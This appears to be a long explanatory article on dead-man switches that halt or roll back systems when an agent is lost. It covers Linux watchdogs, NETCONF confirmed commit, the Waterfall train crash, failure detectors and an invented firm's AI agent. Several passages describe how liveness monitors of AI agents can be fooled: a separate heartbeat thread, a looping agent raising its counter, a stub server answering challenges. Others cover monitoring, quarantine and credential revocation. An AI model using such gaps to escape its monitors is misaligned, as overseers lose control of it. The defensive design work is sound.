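# Dead-man switches that halt or roll back an environment when an agent is destroyed

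## What a dead-man switch is and how one undoes changes

A dead-man switch is a mechanism that acts when an expected sign of life stops arriving. The name comes from machines with one human operator. A lawn mower stops its blade when the user lets go of the bar on the handle, and a treadmill cuts its motor when a falling runner pulls the safety cord loose. Engineers have since applied the idea to computers, where the thing that might disappear is usually a program. Some of these switches trigger an action, such as sending a stored message or publishing a decryption key. Others stop or undo changes, which is harder to get right because the switch must leave behind something other people can keep using.

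The *agent* is the person, program or AI system whose loss sets off the switch. The *environment* is everything the agent can change: files, servers, accounts, machinery. A switch can *halt* the environment, which stops further changes but leaves earlier ones in place, or perform a *rollback*, which returns all or part of it to an earlier state. A rollback needs a *restore point*, a saved state to return to. The *safe state* is the condition the switch puts the environment in, though it may not actually be safe. Halting is usually safe for a train, for example, but not for a ventilator.

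A kill switch can do all of this too, but someone has to be there, notice the danger and press it in time. A dead-man switch doesn't need anyone to press it, because it acts by default unless the agent keeps doing something to hold it off. The drawback is the *false trigger*, where the sign of life goes missing and the switch acts even though the agent is fine. The opposite error is the *missed trigger*, where the agent is gone and the switch does nothing.

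### Heartbeat, detector, timeout, action

Every dead-man switch has four parts. The *heartbeat* is a sign of life that the agent sends or renews at regular intervals. The *detector* monitors the heartbeat. The *timeout* is the length of silence after which the agent counts as lost, and the *action* is what the switch then does to the environment.

The watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer whose software has frozen, clearly shows all four. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) describes how Linux uses one. A small background program writes to a special file at regular intervals (every 10 seconds in one of Weingel's samples), and each write postpones the reset. If the writes stop, the circuit resets the machine once the timeout has passed. Because the detector is hardware, the memory fault or system bug that kills the background program doesn't also stop the countdown.

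Weingel's account describes two refinements that are useful well beyond watchdogs. The first distinguishes a planned exit from a crash, since the program goes silent in both cases. With some drivers, a program that is shutting down on purpose writes a capital V immediately before it closes the file, and the driver turns the watchdog off. If the file closes without the V, the driver leaves the timer running, as it would after a crash. The second refinement is a warning shortly before the reset. With a timeout of 60 seconds and a "pretimeout" of 10, the warning goes off after 50 seconds, which leaves time to record what went wrong before the reset erases the evidence.

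### Three uses that need different designs

What the action should be depends on what the agent was doing when it vanished.

If the agent was operating a machine, the danger is that the machine will keep moving, so the switch has to stop it quickly. US law, for example, requires the blade of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go. The switch doesn't need a record of earlier states, because the mowing doesn't need to be undone.

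A worker lost in the middle of a task creates a different problem because the work is left half finished. Some records have moved and others haven't, or a server has half of its new settings. Halting preserves that state, so the switch needs a restore point and a way to tell the worker's changes from everyone else's. Unlike the mower's switch, it can often wait a few minutes before acting.

Some agents are guards, which change little themselves but watch or restrain something else, as a monitoring program does when it checks another program's actions. When a guard is destroyed, nothing visibly breaks, and the thing it guarded carries on unwatched. Undoing the guard's own work would achieve nothing, so the switch has to freeze what the guard was guarding until a guard is back. Weingel describes a rough version of this. On a basic driver, closing the special file turns the watchdog off, so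 a crash of the background program would leave the computer running unprotected. A setting called "no way out" prevents the watchdog from being turned off once it has started, so a crash of the background program then leads to a reset. A reset is cruder than a freeze, but both rest on the judgment that stopping a service is better than running it unguarded.

### A complete design: the confirmed commit

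Network engineers have had a working dead-man switch, one that acts when the worker is lost, for about twenty years. An engineer usually changes a distant router's settings over the same network that the router serves, so one wrong line can cut the connection needed to correct the mistake. Mike (2022), an operator writing on a network operators' mailing list, recalled typing errors that meant sending someone to a site hours away to regain control.

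The remedy, called "confirmed commit", is part of NETCONF, the Network Configuration Protocol, a standard way for a program to change the settings of network equipment. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), also known as RFC 6241, defines it. A device that supports it keeps a running configuration, which is in force, and a candidate configuration, which is a draft. Editing the draft does not affect the network. If the program locks the draft and then fails while editing it, the device discards the unfinished edits, much as a database drops an unfinished transaction.

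When the draft is ready, the program commits it, and the draft becomes the running configuration. An ordinary commit is final. A *confirmed* commit also takes full effect, but only provisionally, and the device starts a timer, set to 600 seconds by default. If an ordinary commit arrives before the timer runs out, the change stays. Otherwise, the device must restore the previous configuration. The device also restores it if the session (the open connection over which the program made the change) ends early.

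The name "confirmed commit" is misleading because the commit still needs confirming, as Hansford (2013) pointed out in *RFC Errata*, the public list of corrections to internet standards.

Of the four parts, the detector is on the device, the timeout is 600 seconds and the action is a rollback. The sign of life is a single message rather than a regular beat. It is a good choice because it has to travel over the connection that the change might have broken, so a router that has cut itself off cannot receive it. Enns also recommends a sequence of steps that makes the message more informative: lock the configuration, save a copy, load and check the draft, commit it provisionally, test the network (for example, by seeing which other machines still answer), confirm, and release the lock. If the program confirms only when the tests succeed, the message shows that the change passed its tests as well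 as that the program is still there. Most of this benefit is lost if the program confirms automatically, without testing.

The confirmed commit can also work with a true heartbeat. In Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a guide to the company's own equipment, a program can postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit before each deadline. On Hansford's reading, these repeats extend the deadline but don't change the restore point, so if the program stops sending them, the device returns to its state before the first commit. Enns's wording is less explicit about this, and the reviewer of Hansford's correction deferred it to a future edition of the standard, so an engineer would do well to test how a given device behaves.

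The evidence on how well this works for users is anecdotal. Mike wrote that the long trips were over, provided one remembers to use the feature. Another operator in the same discussion described setting an egg timer to remind himself to confirm, because otherwise he would forget and the device would discard good changes. That is a false trigger, since the engineer was at the keyboard and only the sign of life was missing. He was particularly annoyed that the terminal beeped after the rollback instead of a minute before it, when a watchdog's pretimeout would give its warning. DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, replied that one further command restores the changes, because Juniper's software stores both the provisional configuration and the rollback as full commits. Any switch that rolls back would benefit from saving the state it is about to abandon, so that a false trigger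 causes some minutes of irritation but no lost work.

### Why an engineer would switch off the second trigger

The rule that a broken session restores the old configuration was added later. In 2005 the engineers drafting the protocol assumed that the timer would keep running after a session died, and Bierman and Enns (2005) argued over the consequences in *More confirmed-commit issues*. Bierman described a case in which manager A makes a provisional change and loses the connection a moment later. Manager B, unaware of this, takes the lock and starts work on top of A's settings. A returns and can't get the lock. Then A's timer runs out, and the device goes back to the configuration from before A's change while B is still building on the later one. The result might be harmless or devastating, depending on what the two managers were doing. Enns thought the behaviour was simple and easy for operators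 to understand. Bierman called it fragile, and he seems to have had the stronger argument, since B had no way of knowing that a timer was running.

A third participant, Ira McDonald, wanted an immediate rollback whenever a session breaks, and Enns accepted this in the same thread. The rule shortens the dangerous interval. If the device notices the break straight away, B starts from the old configuration and no hidden timer remains.

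But another message in *More confirmed-commit issues* pointed out that the change itself may break the session. When an engineer gives a router a new address, the connection to the old address drops, as it should. If the router treats every dropped session as a sign that the engineer has lost contact, it will restore the old address at once. It will do the same on every further attempt, so the engineer can never complete a good change while the switch is on.

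The answer was a parameter called "persist", which Bierman (2009) put to the working group in *4741bis* as one of several options. It switches off the second trigger and leaves the timer on. The engineer attaches a token, ideally a random string, to the provisional commit. The session can then end without consequences, and the engineer reconnects at the new address, presents the token and confirms. If the new address doesn't work, nobody can reconnect and the timer restores the old one.

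| Before confirmation arrives | Without persist | With persist |
|---|---|---|
| The timer runs out | Device restores the old configuration | Device restores the old configuration |
| The session ends | Device restores it at once | Timer keeps running |
| The device restarts | Device restores it | Device may keep the change pending |
| Someone wants to cancel early | Only from the session that made the change | From any session that has the token |

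Persist also has a drawback. Watsen (2019), in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, confirmed that only the timer or an explicit cancellation ends a persistent commit, and cancelling takes the token. Bierman (2019), in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, complained that if the program that held the token is gone for good, not even an administrator can cancel. The administrator has to wait out the timer or restart the device. Waiting is fine at 600 seconds, but Juniper's software accepts timeouts of up to 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years. Bierman therefore opposed letting a pending commit survive a restart, since the administrator could then only wait. Watsen worried that if the feature didn't work for devices that must restart to apply any new settings, a bad configuration could leave them useless. The correction that Jethanandani (2019) submitted in *RFC Errata* lets each manufacturer decide whether a device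 continues a persistent commit after a restart.

Whether the switch should trigger on a broken session or a timer depends on whether the agent's own work can break the connection. If it can, a broken session is weak evidence that the agent has been destroyed, and the timer is more reliable. Otherwise, a broken session is strong evidence, and waiting ten minutes for the timer gains nothing.

A confirmed commit covers only one device. For changes across several devices, Enns recommends running the same steps on all of them in parallel and restoring them all if any step fails. Enns concedes that a complete all-or-nothing guarantee would be too demanding to be practical. The protocol also has an error message for a failed rollback.

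### An invented example: records and payments

The firm and numbers in this example are invented. The firm's AI agent converts 144,000 customer records to a new format at two records a second, so the job takes 20 hours. The agent also makes a supplier payment every two minutes, averaging $2,000. It sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds to a detector on a separate server. Throughout the job, the sales staff change about six records a minute in the same database.

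As far as the records are concerned, the agent is a worker who might vanish mid-task, so the firm wants a rollback. If it copies the confirmed commit unchanged, with the 600-second timeout and each heartbeat pushing back the deadline, the switch acts after 120 missed heartbeats. That is a generous allowance, but the restore point is the bigger problem, because on Hansford's reading heartbeats don't move it. If the agent dies in the last minute of the job, the switch undoes the agent's work on nearly all of the 144,000 records. If it restores the whole database to do this, it also erases about 7,200 changes by the sales staff (six a minute for 20 hours), who are in the position of Bierman's Manager B.

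So the firm first decides to confirm in batches. Every ten minutes the agent checks and confirms the 1,200 records it has just moved, and the confirmed state becomes the new restore point. If the agent dies, the rollback now undoes at most 1,200 moved records. The sales staff could lose up to 60 changes if the agent's session visibly breaks and the switch acts at once. If the agent hangs with its session still open, the staff keep working through another ten minutes of silence before the switch acts, and they could lose up to 120.

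Enns would reduce that number to zero by locking the configuration, and strongly advises doing so wherever several people share a configuration. A lock on a router lasts a few minutes, but in this firm it would keep the sales staff out of their customer records for 20 hours. The switch will therefore have to separate the agent's changes from the staff's.

Restoring the database doesn't bring back the money from the five payments in a batch, worth $10,000. These payments require *compensation*, a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one nobody can erase.

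The firm's switch can also fire while the agent is still running, because the detector sits on a separate server and the link between them may fail. The agent then goes on writing to a database that the switch has just rolled back. A router hardly has this problem, because it is both the detector and the thing to restore, and an engineer whose session has ended can't change anything without opening a new one. One defence for the firm is *fencing*, which makes the database and the bank refuse requests from an agent that the detector has declared lost. Another is to grant the agent its access as a *lease*, a permission that expires unless the agent renews it, so that access ends even if the detector can reach neither the agent nor the bank.

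## Deciding what counts as the loss of the agent

A dead-man switch detects the destruction of an agent only indirectly, through the absence of something a working agent normally produces, such as pressure on a pedal, an open connection or a message every few seconds. The switch fails to trigger if this signal continues after the agent is destroyed, and triggers falsely if the signal stops while the agent still exists.

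An agent can be lost in at least six ways, and no single proxy for loss detects them all. A crash ends the program. A lost connection leaves the agent running but out of reach. In a hang, the program still exists but has stopped working. A human agent can similarly become incapacitated. In a takeover, someone else controls the agent or its credentials. Finally, a copy can replace the original and continue under its name.

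| Loss | What still looks normal | A stand-in that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing, once the messages stop | A regular heartbeat or an open session |
| Lost connection | The agent's work, seen from its own side | A heartbeat that travels over the same connection |
| Hang | The process, the session and perhaps the heartbeat | A count of completed work |
| Incapacity | Steady pressure on a control | A fresh response to a prompt |
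| Takeover | Almost everything, including correct answers | Evidence from an independent observer |
| Replacement by a copy | Credentials, memory and work | A number that belongs to one running copy at a time |

The detector stops receiving signals from the agent whether the agent has crashed or only lost its connection. If a switch can't distinguish the two, it should assume the agent is still running and block its access to the environment before restoring anything.

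### The pedal at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station in New South Wales, accelerated at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver had very probably become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station, possibly because of his heart. A Special Commission of Inquiry found that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest. The train had a dead-man system for this emergency, but it didn't apply the brakes.

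The driver could keep the emergency brake off either by holding a foot pedal in its middle position or by keeping the power handle twisted. Pressing the pedal too lightly or too hard applied the brake. The upper limit seems to be a precaution against a driver slumping onto the pedal.

The precaution didn't work for heavy drivers. The investigators had three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight (about 118 kg) feign incapacity in a simulator, then repeated some of the trials in the unused cab of a moving train. A person over 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal held it in position by the weight of the legs alone. Someone of the driver's build could also hold it there with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee or foot wedged in the footwell. The handle sometimes stayed twisted too.

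Measurements of the pedals on this train and five others help explain the result. Setting a pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 9 kg, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. A slack leg could therefore hold a pedal in position even if it pressed too lightly to set it in the first place.

After the crash, the investigators tested the dead-man system and found that it worked correctly. The routine checks would not have exposed the problem either. Every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, which showed that the pedal responded to a foot, but not what it would do under an unconscious driver. A dead-man switch can fail even when every part works, if the condition it detects is a poor stand-in for the loss of the agent.

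In November 1988, 14 years before the accident, an instructor warned the railway that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer at first couldn't reproduce this, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kg. After the accident, the manufacturer's solicitors argued that nobody can design a pedal without limitations and that the railway's specification hadn't required one. They may be right that every pedal has limitations, which is a reason not to rely on a pedal alone.

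Some drivers also deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. The investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, and in eight of them a gum-like substance that would help a stick to grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, and the investigators attributed the accident itself to the weight of the driver's legs. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) distinguishes isolation, the removal of a safety system under an authorised procedure, from circumvention, its removal in any other way. Drivers had complained of injuries resembling repetitive strain from using the dead-man system, and people are more likely to circumvent a system that is painful to use.

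Letting the driver hold off the brake with either a pedal or a handle made the system more comfortable to use but less likely to detect an unconscious driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unconscious driver has a 10% chance of holding the pedal in place and an independent 10% chance of holding the handle. The brake would then fail to come on in 19% of cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the system required both, it would fail in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1), but briefly releasing either one would stop the train.

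The railway's other defence was a kill switch, an emergency brake operated by the guard at the back of the train. He realised something was wrong only when the train didn't slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Kill switches usually fail this way, with the operator recognising the problem too late to act. Other drivers often exceeded the speed limit on that stretch, nobody had trained the guard to recognise a train out of control, and some guards hesitated to challenge a driver.

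The NSW Ministry of Transport recommended correcting the pedals, particularly for drivers over 110 kg, and preventing anyone from using cab equipment to defeat a safety device. It also recommended research into tamper-proof ways to monitor a driver's alertness continuously. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), a progress report by Australia's national rail safety regulator (ONRSR), lists the Special Commission's recommendations. The Commission wanted every train to have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver, and the government supported this in principle. The Commission also called for automatic train protection, which can brake a train that is going too fast. That recommendation was still open in 2018, with a target date of May 2021. The government had warned that the version the Commission wanted would require replacing every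 trackside signal on the network.

Automatic train protection monitors the train instead of the driver, so it doesn't need an indirect measure of the driver's condition. It can slow a speeding train whether the driver is unconscious, distracted or reckless. Where engineers can define a dangerous state of the environment this clearly, a limit on the environment is a valuable second defence because it doesn't require them to predict how the agent might fail.

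### Asking for a fresh response

Vigilance devices require the driver to respond to prompts, because a limp leg can supply steady pressure but can't press a button when a light comes on. A typical device waits, shows a light, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver still hasn't responded. On "task-linked" versions, ordinary driving actions also count as responses, so a busy driver has to acknowledge fewer prompts.

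The Waterfall train had no vigilance device, although several other types of train in the state did. The train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the device on one of those other types would have braked the train in time. The device would only have had to slow the train below about 110 km/h, the speed at which it would overturn on that curve.

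That result depends on the track as well as the device. Only vigilance devices that were both task-linked and sensitive to speed could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds, and the NSW Ministry of Transport noted that a train elsewhere might reach a dangerous speed sooner than that. It therefore did not accept vigilance control as a completely reliable substitute for a dead-man pedal. The two work better together because the pedal responds at once when a driver falls away from the controls, and the vigilance device eventually detects a driver who has slumped onto them.

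A recent response proves only that someone can respond. A drowsy driver may press the button out of habit, an alert driver may still take a curve too fast, and an intruder can learn which button to press.

### Heartbeats that outlive the work

Software can have the same fault as the pedal. A program can run several threads of work at the same time, and a programmer may give the heartbeat its own thread so that a long calculation doesn't delay it. If the thread doing the real work freezes, the heartbeat continues and the detector registers a healthy agent. The Linux watchdog described earlier has the same weakness if one program does the work and another postpones the reset.

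*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for AI agents to report their condition to a monitoring server. It is mainly relevant here because it has separate rules for agents that fall silent and for agents that keep reporting while hung or compromised. The proposal is at version 0.1, no standards body has endorsed it, and independent developers have yet to test it.

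Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and the server marks it "unreachable" after two and a half intervals without a message. An agent that shuts down on purpose sends a sign-off first, which serves the same purpose as the capital V in the Linux watchdog. If an unreachable agent sends any message, the server removes the label. That is reasonable on a dashboard, where correcting a label has no side effects, but it would be a poor rule for a switch that has already rolled back a database, because the returning agent would resume work on records that the rollback had changed.

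Gosmar and colleagues advise sending the heartbeat from the agent's main work loop and including a counter, so that a hang can be detected. The agent raises the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a call to a language model or a tool. Under an optional rule, the server marks the agent "stalled" if the agent has a task in progress and the counter hasn't risen for a period the agent declared in advance. The rule exempts tasks that are waiting for human approval or for another agent, so these waits don't cause false triggers.

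The counter is a better stand-in than a bare heartbeat, but it measures activity, so an agent stuck in a loop can keep raising it by repeating the same useless model call. The agent also does its own counting. A dead-man switch would work better if the detector counted results in the environment, such as finished records in a database.

A challenge is the software counterpart of a vigilance device. The protocol's challenge is very weak. When an agent misses its deadline, the server may send it a web request, and any success code counts as an answer. A small web server running beside a frozen agent could return that code. Gosmar and colleagues use the result only to refine the explanation shown to operators, not to restore the agent's status, which seems right.

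A stronger challenge would require an answer that only the working parts of the agent can produce. If the agent converts customer records, for example, the detector could insert a dummy record and check that the agent converts it correctly. The record would need new random contents each time so that a stored answer could not pass. Such tests take up some of the agent's time and leave dummy records to clean up. They can also miss an agent that converts simple test records correctly but damages complicated real ones.

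Neither a counter nor a challenge reliably reveals a takeover. An intruder who controls the agent doesn't have to forge anything, because the agent can still complete steps and answer questions itself. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that no liveness check alone can expose such an agent, so they let supervising programs, other agents, human operators and "guardrails" (programs that screen an agent's output) report on it. If another agent reports that its calls are timing out, the server shows that report beside the suspect agent's own. A quarantine by a guardrail or an operator carries more weight, and the agent can't lift it.

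The operator can then revoke the credentials the agent uses to report. The server rejects the agent's messages from that point and soon marks it unreachable. This is useful for a dead-man switch, which can't detect a takeover but can detect that an agent has stopped reporting. Someone or something still has to notice the takeover first. If the guardrail itself stops reporting, Gosmar and colleagues suggest restricting the agents it was watching until it returns, as the loss of a guard requires.

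### Which copy is the agent?

An AI agent may run as several copies at once, or stop and restart from saved memory on another machine. The designer of a switch therefore has to specify whether the process, the session, the credentials or the task must survive for the agent to count as alive.

The process, meaning one running instance of the program, is easy to monitor because the computer it runs on can report when it ends. But processes also end for routine reasons such as updates, so a switch that monitors the process will treat every restart as the loss of the agent. The session is even more fragile because an agent's own work can break its connection, which is why network engineers needed the "persist" option.

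Credentials survive both restarts and broken connections, but they don't identify who is using them. With persist, anyone who presents the token can confirm the change, which could include a thief or an old copy of the agent that someone forgot to shut down.

The remaining choice is to count the agent as alive as long as the task advances, whichever worker is doing it. This works well when the workers are interchangeable and repeating a step does no harm. It works badly for payments, because two copies doing the same task could each make the same payment, and the switch would register this as progress.

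Gosmar and colleagues address a version of this problem in agents that exist only for one request. Several short-lived instances may serve one logical agent, and nothing sends heartbeats between requests. The paper recommends that a longer-lived component, such as the hosting platform, report on the agent's behalf under a single identifier. This suits a dashboard, but in a dead-man switch it risks the same problem as a separate heartbeat thread, because the platform may keep reporting after the last instance has failed. A shared identifier can also hide losses if the instances send their own messages under it, since one healthy instance can make them all appear to be running.

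Whether an agent counts as lost should depend on what a restart would lose. If a replacement can establish exactly where its predecessor stopped, the agent can count as surviving as long as its task continues. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the end of the process as a loss, even when an identical copy is ready to take over.

### The firm's decision

Suppose the firm's agent in the invented example sends its heartbeat from a separate thread, and its main work freezes 4 hours into the 20-hour job. The heartbeat continues, so the switch does nothing. If nobody checks until the job is due to finish, 115,200 of the 144,000 records will still be in the old format, and 480 supplier payments worth $960,000 won't have gone out.

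The firm therefore lets a heartbeat postpone the switch only if the number of finished records has risen since the last heartbeat. The detector reads this number from the database. The agent moves two records a second, or ten between heartbeats. Payments need a separate check, because the agent makes only one every 24 heartbeats and could stop paying suppliers while still moving records.

The firm considers the agent lost when its *run* ends. A run is one process working under credentials that the firm issues for that start alone. Each run has a number, and the detector counts only records that carry the current one. A replacement is a new run even if it loads the same memory, so the switch treats the old run as lost and the replacement starts from the last confirmed batch. This strict rule is practical because the firm confirms its work in batches, so a restart loses less than 1% of the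 job. Without the batches, the firm would have good reason to let a replacement continue where the old run stopped.

The strictness is meant to prevent duplicate payments. Suppose the first run has only lost its connection to the detector, and the hosting service starts a copy from memory saved ten minutes earlier. The copy has no record of the last five payments and may make them again, for another $10,000. If the original is still working, both may continue paying the same suppliers. So the firm revokes the old run's credentials before it issues new ones, and the new run has to read the bank's list of completed payments before it makes any.

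A thief who controls the current run and keeps converting records would pass all these checks. The firm therefore also limits the environment, an idea borrowed from automatic train protection. The bank refuses any payment to an account that isn't on the firm's supplier list, and each refusal alerts an employee who can revoke the run's credentials. An inflated payment to a genuine supplier would still go through.

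## Setting the heartbeat and the timeout

Any timeout is a compromise, because a dead agent and a slow one look identical from outside. A longer timeout makes a false trigger less likely, but if the agent is dead, it leaves the environment without a working agent for longer.

### Why no timeout is certain

In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, that no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of programs will agree on a yes or no, such as whether to save or discard a transaction, if even one of them might stop without warning. The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives, but that nothing limits how long it takes or how slowly a program may run, and that the programs have no synchronised clocks with which to time one another.

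The proof shows how the group can stay undecided forever. At least one starting position must leave both answers possible. From any position that does, the messages can arrive in an order that delivers the oldest one waiting and still leaves both answers possible. Repeating this step keeps the group undecided even though every program is running and every message gets through. The possibility that one program is dead is enough to cause this, because the others must be able to decide without waiting for it.

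This proof assumes, rather than concludes, that a dead program can't be distinguished from a slow one. Because delays are unlimited, a live agent's next message might take a second longer than whatever timeout a designer chooses. The theorem is most relevant to switches with several detectors, because without some assumption about timing, nothing guarantees that the detectors will agree on whether the agent is lost. Fischer and colleagues added that such problems may still be solvable in practice under more realistic assumptions about timing. Anyone who chooses a timeout is making an assumption of this kind.

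*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) examines how good a failure detector has to be if it sometimes makes mistakes. It describes detectors by two properties. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every program that has crashed, and *accuracy* limits how often it suspects programs that haven't. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by always suspecting everything or accurate by never suspecting anything. In a dead-man switch, poor completeness leads to missed triggers and poor accuracy to false ones.

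Chandra and Toueg proved that programs can reach agreement even with a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes, provided that a majority of the programs keep working and the detector eventually leaves at least one of them unsuspected for long enough. Their method tolerates so many mistakes because a wrong suspicion may stall agreement but never makes the programs settle on contradictory answers. A wrong suspicion can do more harm in a dead-man switch, because the switch acts on it and a rollback can destroy good work.

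Chandra and Toueg outline one scheme in which a detector lengthens its timeout whenever a program it suspected of having crashed turns out to be alive. A switch that used this scheme would have to trigger falsely before each adjustment, and anyone able to block heartbeats could deliberately lengthen the timeout. It seems better to adjust the timeout based on near misses, by recording long silences that ended just before the switch would have triggered.

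### Measuring speed and mistakes

To compare timeouts, a designer needs numbers for both kinds of error. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed three measures:

- *Detection time* runs from the agent's crash to the moment the detector begins to suspect it permanently.
- *Mistake rate* is how often the detector wrongly begins to suspect a live agent.
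- *Mistake duration* is how long the detector takes to correct such a mistake.

Accuracy needs two measures because detectors that are wrong for the same share of the time can make mistakes at different rates. One detector might be wrong for 4 seconds in every 16, and another for 1 second in every 4. Both are right about a live agent 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If each mistake triggers a rollback, the mistake rate matters most, since correcting the mistake a second later doesn't restore the discarded work. If a mistake triggers a halt that ends when the heartbeat returns, the mistake's duration matters too.

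Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual timer, which restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the network delays the agent's last heartbeat, the countdown starts late, so the worst-case detection time is the timeout plus the longest possible delay. They instead count from the time the agent was due to send each heartbeat. Detection then takes at most the heartbeat interval plus a fixed allowance, however long the last message takes. The simplest version needs synchronised clocks.

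In one worked example, the detector must detect a failure within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of heartbeats and delays the rest by an average of 0.02 seconds. The method gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and an allowance of 20.03 seconds, so the detector reports a suspected failure only if three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive in time.

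### What bad timeouts cost

A timeout can be far too long because nobody changed the default. *When TCP sockets refuse to die* (2019) explains that an idle TCP network connection has no timer running, so it can stay open forever if the machine at the other end dies. A program can turn on "keepalive", which sends probes over an idle connection and closes it if nothing answers. *Using TCP keepalive under Linux* gives the default settings as 7,200 seconds before the first probe, 75 seconds between probes and nine probes. With these settings, Linux can take 7,875 seconds, or about 2 hours and 11 minutes, to notice a dead client.

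That may be acceptable for clearing abandoned connections from a server, but it would be far too long for the firm in the invented example. If the firm used an open connection as its sign of life, the sales staff could make almost 800 changes before the switch detected that the agent had been destroyed. Rolling back the whole database would then erase those changes.

The code-hosting company GitHub had the opposite problem in October 2018. According to its *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut the connection between its main data centre on the US East Coast and a nearby network hub for 43 seconds. GitHub ran copies of a program called Orchestrator at several sites to choose which database servers accepted changes. The copies outside the data centre formed a majority and transferred the job of accepting changes to servers on the West Coast, although the East Coast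 servers were still running.

The East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of changes that never reached the West Coast, which then accepted nearly 40 minutes of new ones before engineers began planning the repair. Each coast now had changes that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back. Its service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break in the connection. GitHub lost no user data, but it had to reconcile some changes by hand. More than five million automated notifications to other systems piled up, and GitHub's software discarded about 200,000 of them because they had passed an expiry limit, a timeout that nobody had set with a day-long outage in mind.

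Orchestrator had behaved as configured. Any timeout longer than 43 seconds would have avoided this failover but would also have delayed every necessary one. GitHub instead decided to stop Orchestrator from moving the main databases between regions. This was probably the better remedy, because it limited the damage from a mistaken failover without slowing detection.

Most defaults for programs that monitor one another lie between these extremes. *A Pathophysiological Model-Driven Communication for Dynamic Distributed Medical Best Practice Guidance Systems* (Hosseini, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds between hospital programs and treats three successive misses as a termination. These numbers come from standards for simulation and for messaging in space. The system then sends the silent program a message declaring it dead, and if the program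 is still running, it shuts itself down. This prevents two versions from working at once, but it also means that every false suspicion shuts down a working program.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to run a smart home. A supervising agent marks another as unresponsive after it misses two heartbeat intervals. The default is 60 seconds, but Zhan and colleagues don't specify whether that covers one interval or both, so the wait is either one minute or two. The message server also announces unexpected disconnections, which can reveal some crashes sooner. The published results come from one testbed of four agents and about ten devices and don't include a rate of false suspicions, so they can't show whether 60 seconds is a good choice.

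### Why six missed heartbeats aren't one in a trillion

The firm's agent also sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds, so Hosseini and colleagues' rule would give it a 15-second timeout. If the firm runs jobs like this one back to back, the agent sends about 6.3 million heartbeats a year. Suppose the network loses 1% of them, each independently of the others. The chance of losing any particular three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, which would produce about six false triggers a year. The chance of losing six in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. A timeout slightly over 30 seconds, to give the sixth heartbeat time to arrive, would produce a false trigger about once in 160,000 years.

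Real links lose heartbeats in bursts rather than independently. For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent a heartbeat roughly every tenth of a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. Only 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats went missing, but 48 runs of losses were longer than 25 heartbeats. The longest run was 1,093 heartbeats, almost two minutes of silence, although neither machine failed. If the losses had been independent, even a run of three would probably not have occurred.

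The five longest silences each lasted more than 50 seconds, so a 30-second timeout would have produced at least five false triggers that week. This was an intercontinental connection in 2004, and a modern link inside one data centre should be much more reliable. But the GitHub outage began with a 43-second break between two sites on the same coast.

Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that heartbeats are independent, which they warn holds only if the heartbeats are far enough apart. Sending heartbeats more often therefore reduces false triggers much less than calculated. With a heartbeat every second and a 1% chance of losing each one, the calculated chance of a false trigger after 30 seconds is 0.01³⁰, but a cable unplugged for 43 seconds would still block all 30 heartbeats.

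The firm has to measure how often its link fails for longer than each possible timeout. Suppose its log for the past year contains 30 outages longer than 15 seconds. Of these, 12 lasted longer than 30 seconds, 3 longer than two minutes and 1 longer than ten minutes. With a 30-second timeout, the firm should expect about 12 false triggers a year, whereas the independent calculation predicted practically none.

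### A suspicion level that rises with silence

Hayashibara and colleagues designed a detector that produces a number, φ (phi), instead of a verdict. The number rises as the silence lengthens, and each user of the detector chooses the level at which to act. The formula is

φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the probability that a live agent's next heartbeat takes longer than that to arrive. When φ is 1, a live agent would be silent for this long about 10% of the time. At 2 the figure is 1%, and at 3 it is 0.1%.

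The detector estimates P(t) from the intervals between recent heartbeats (the last 1,000 intervals in most of the experiments). It calculates their mean and standard deviation and assumes that they follow a normal distribution. If the firm's heartbeats arrive every 5 seconds with a standard deviation of half a second, φ is about 1.6 after 6 seconds of silence and 4.5 after 7.

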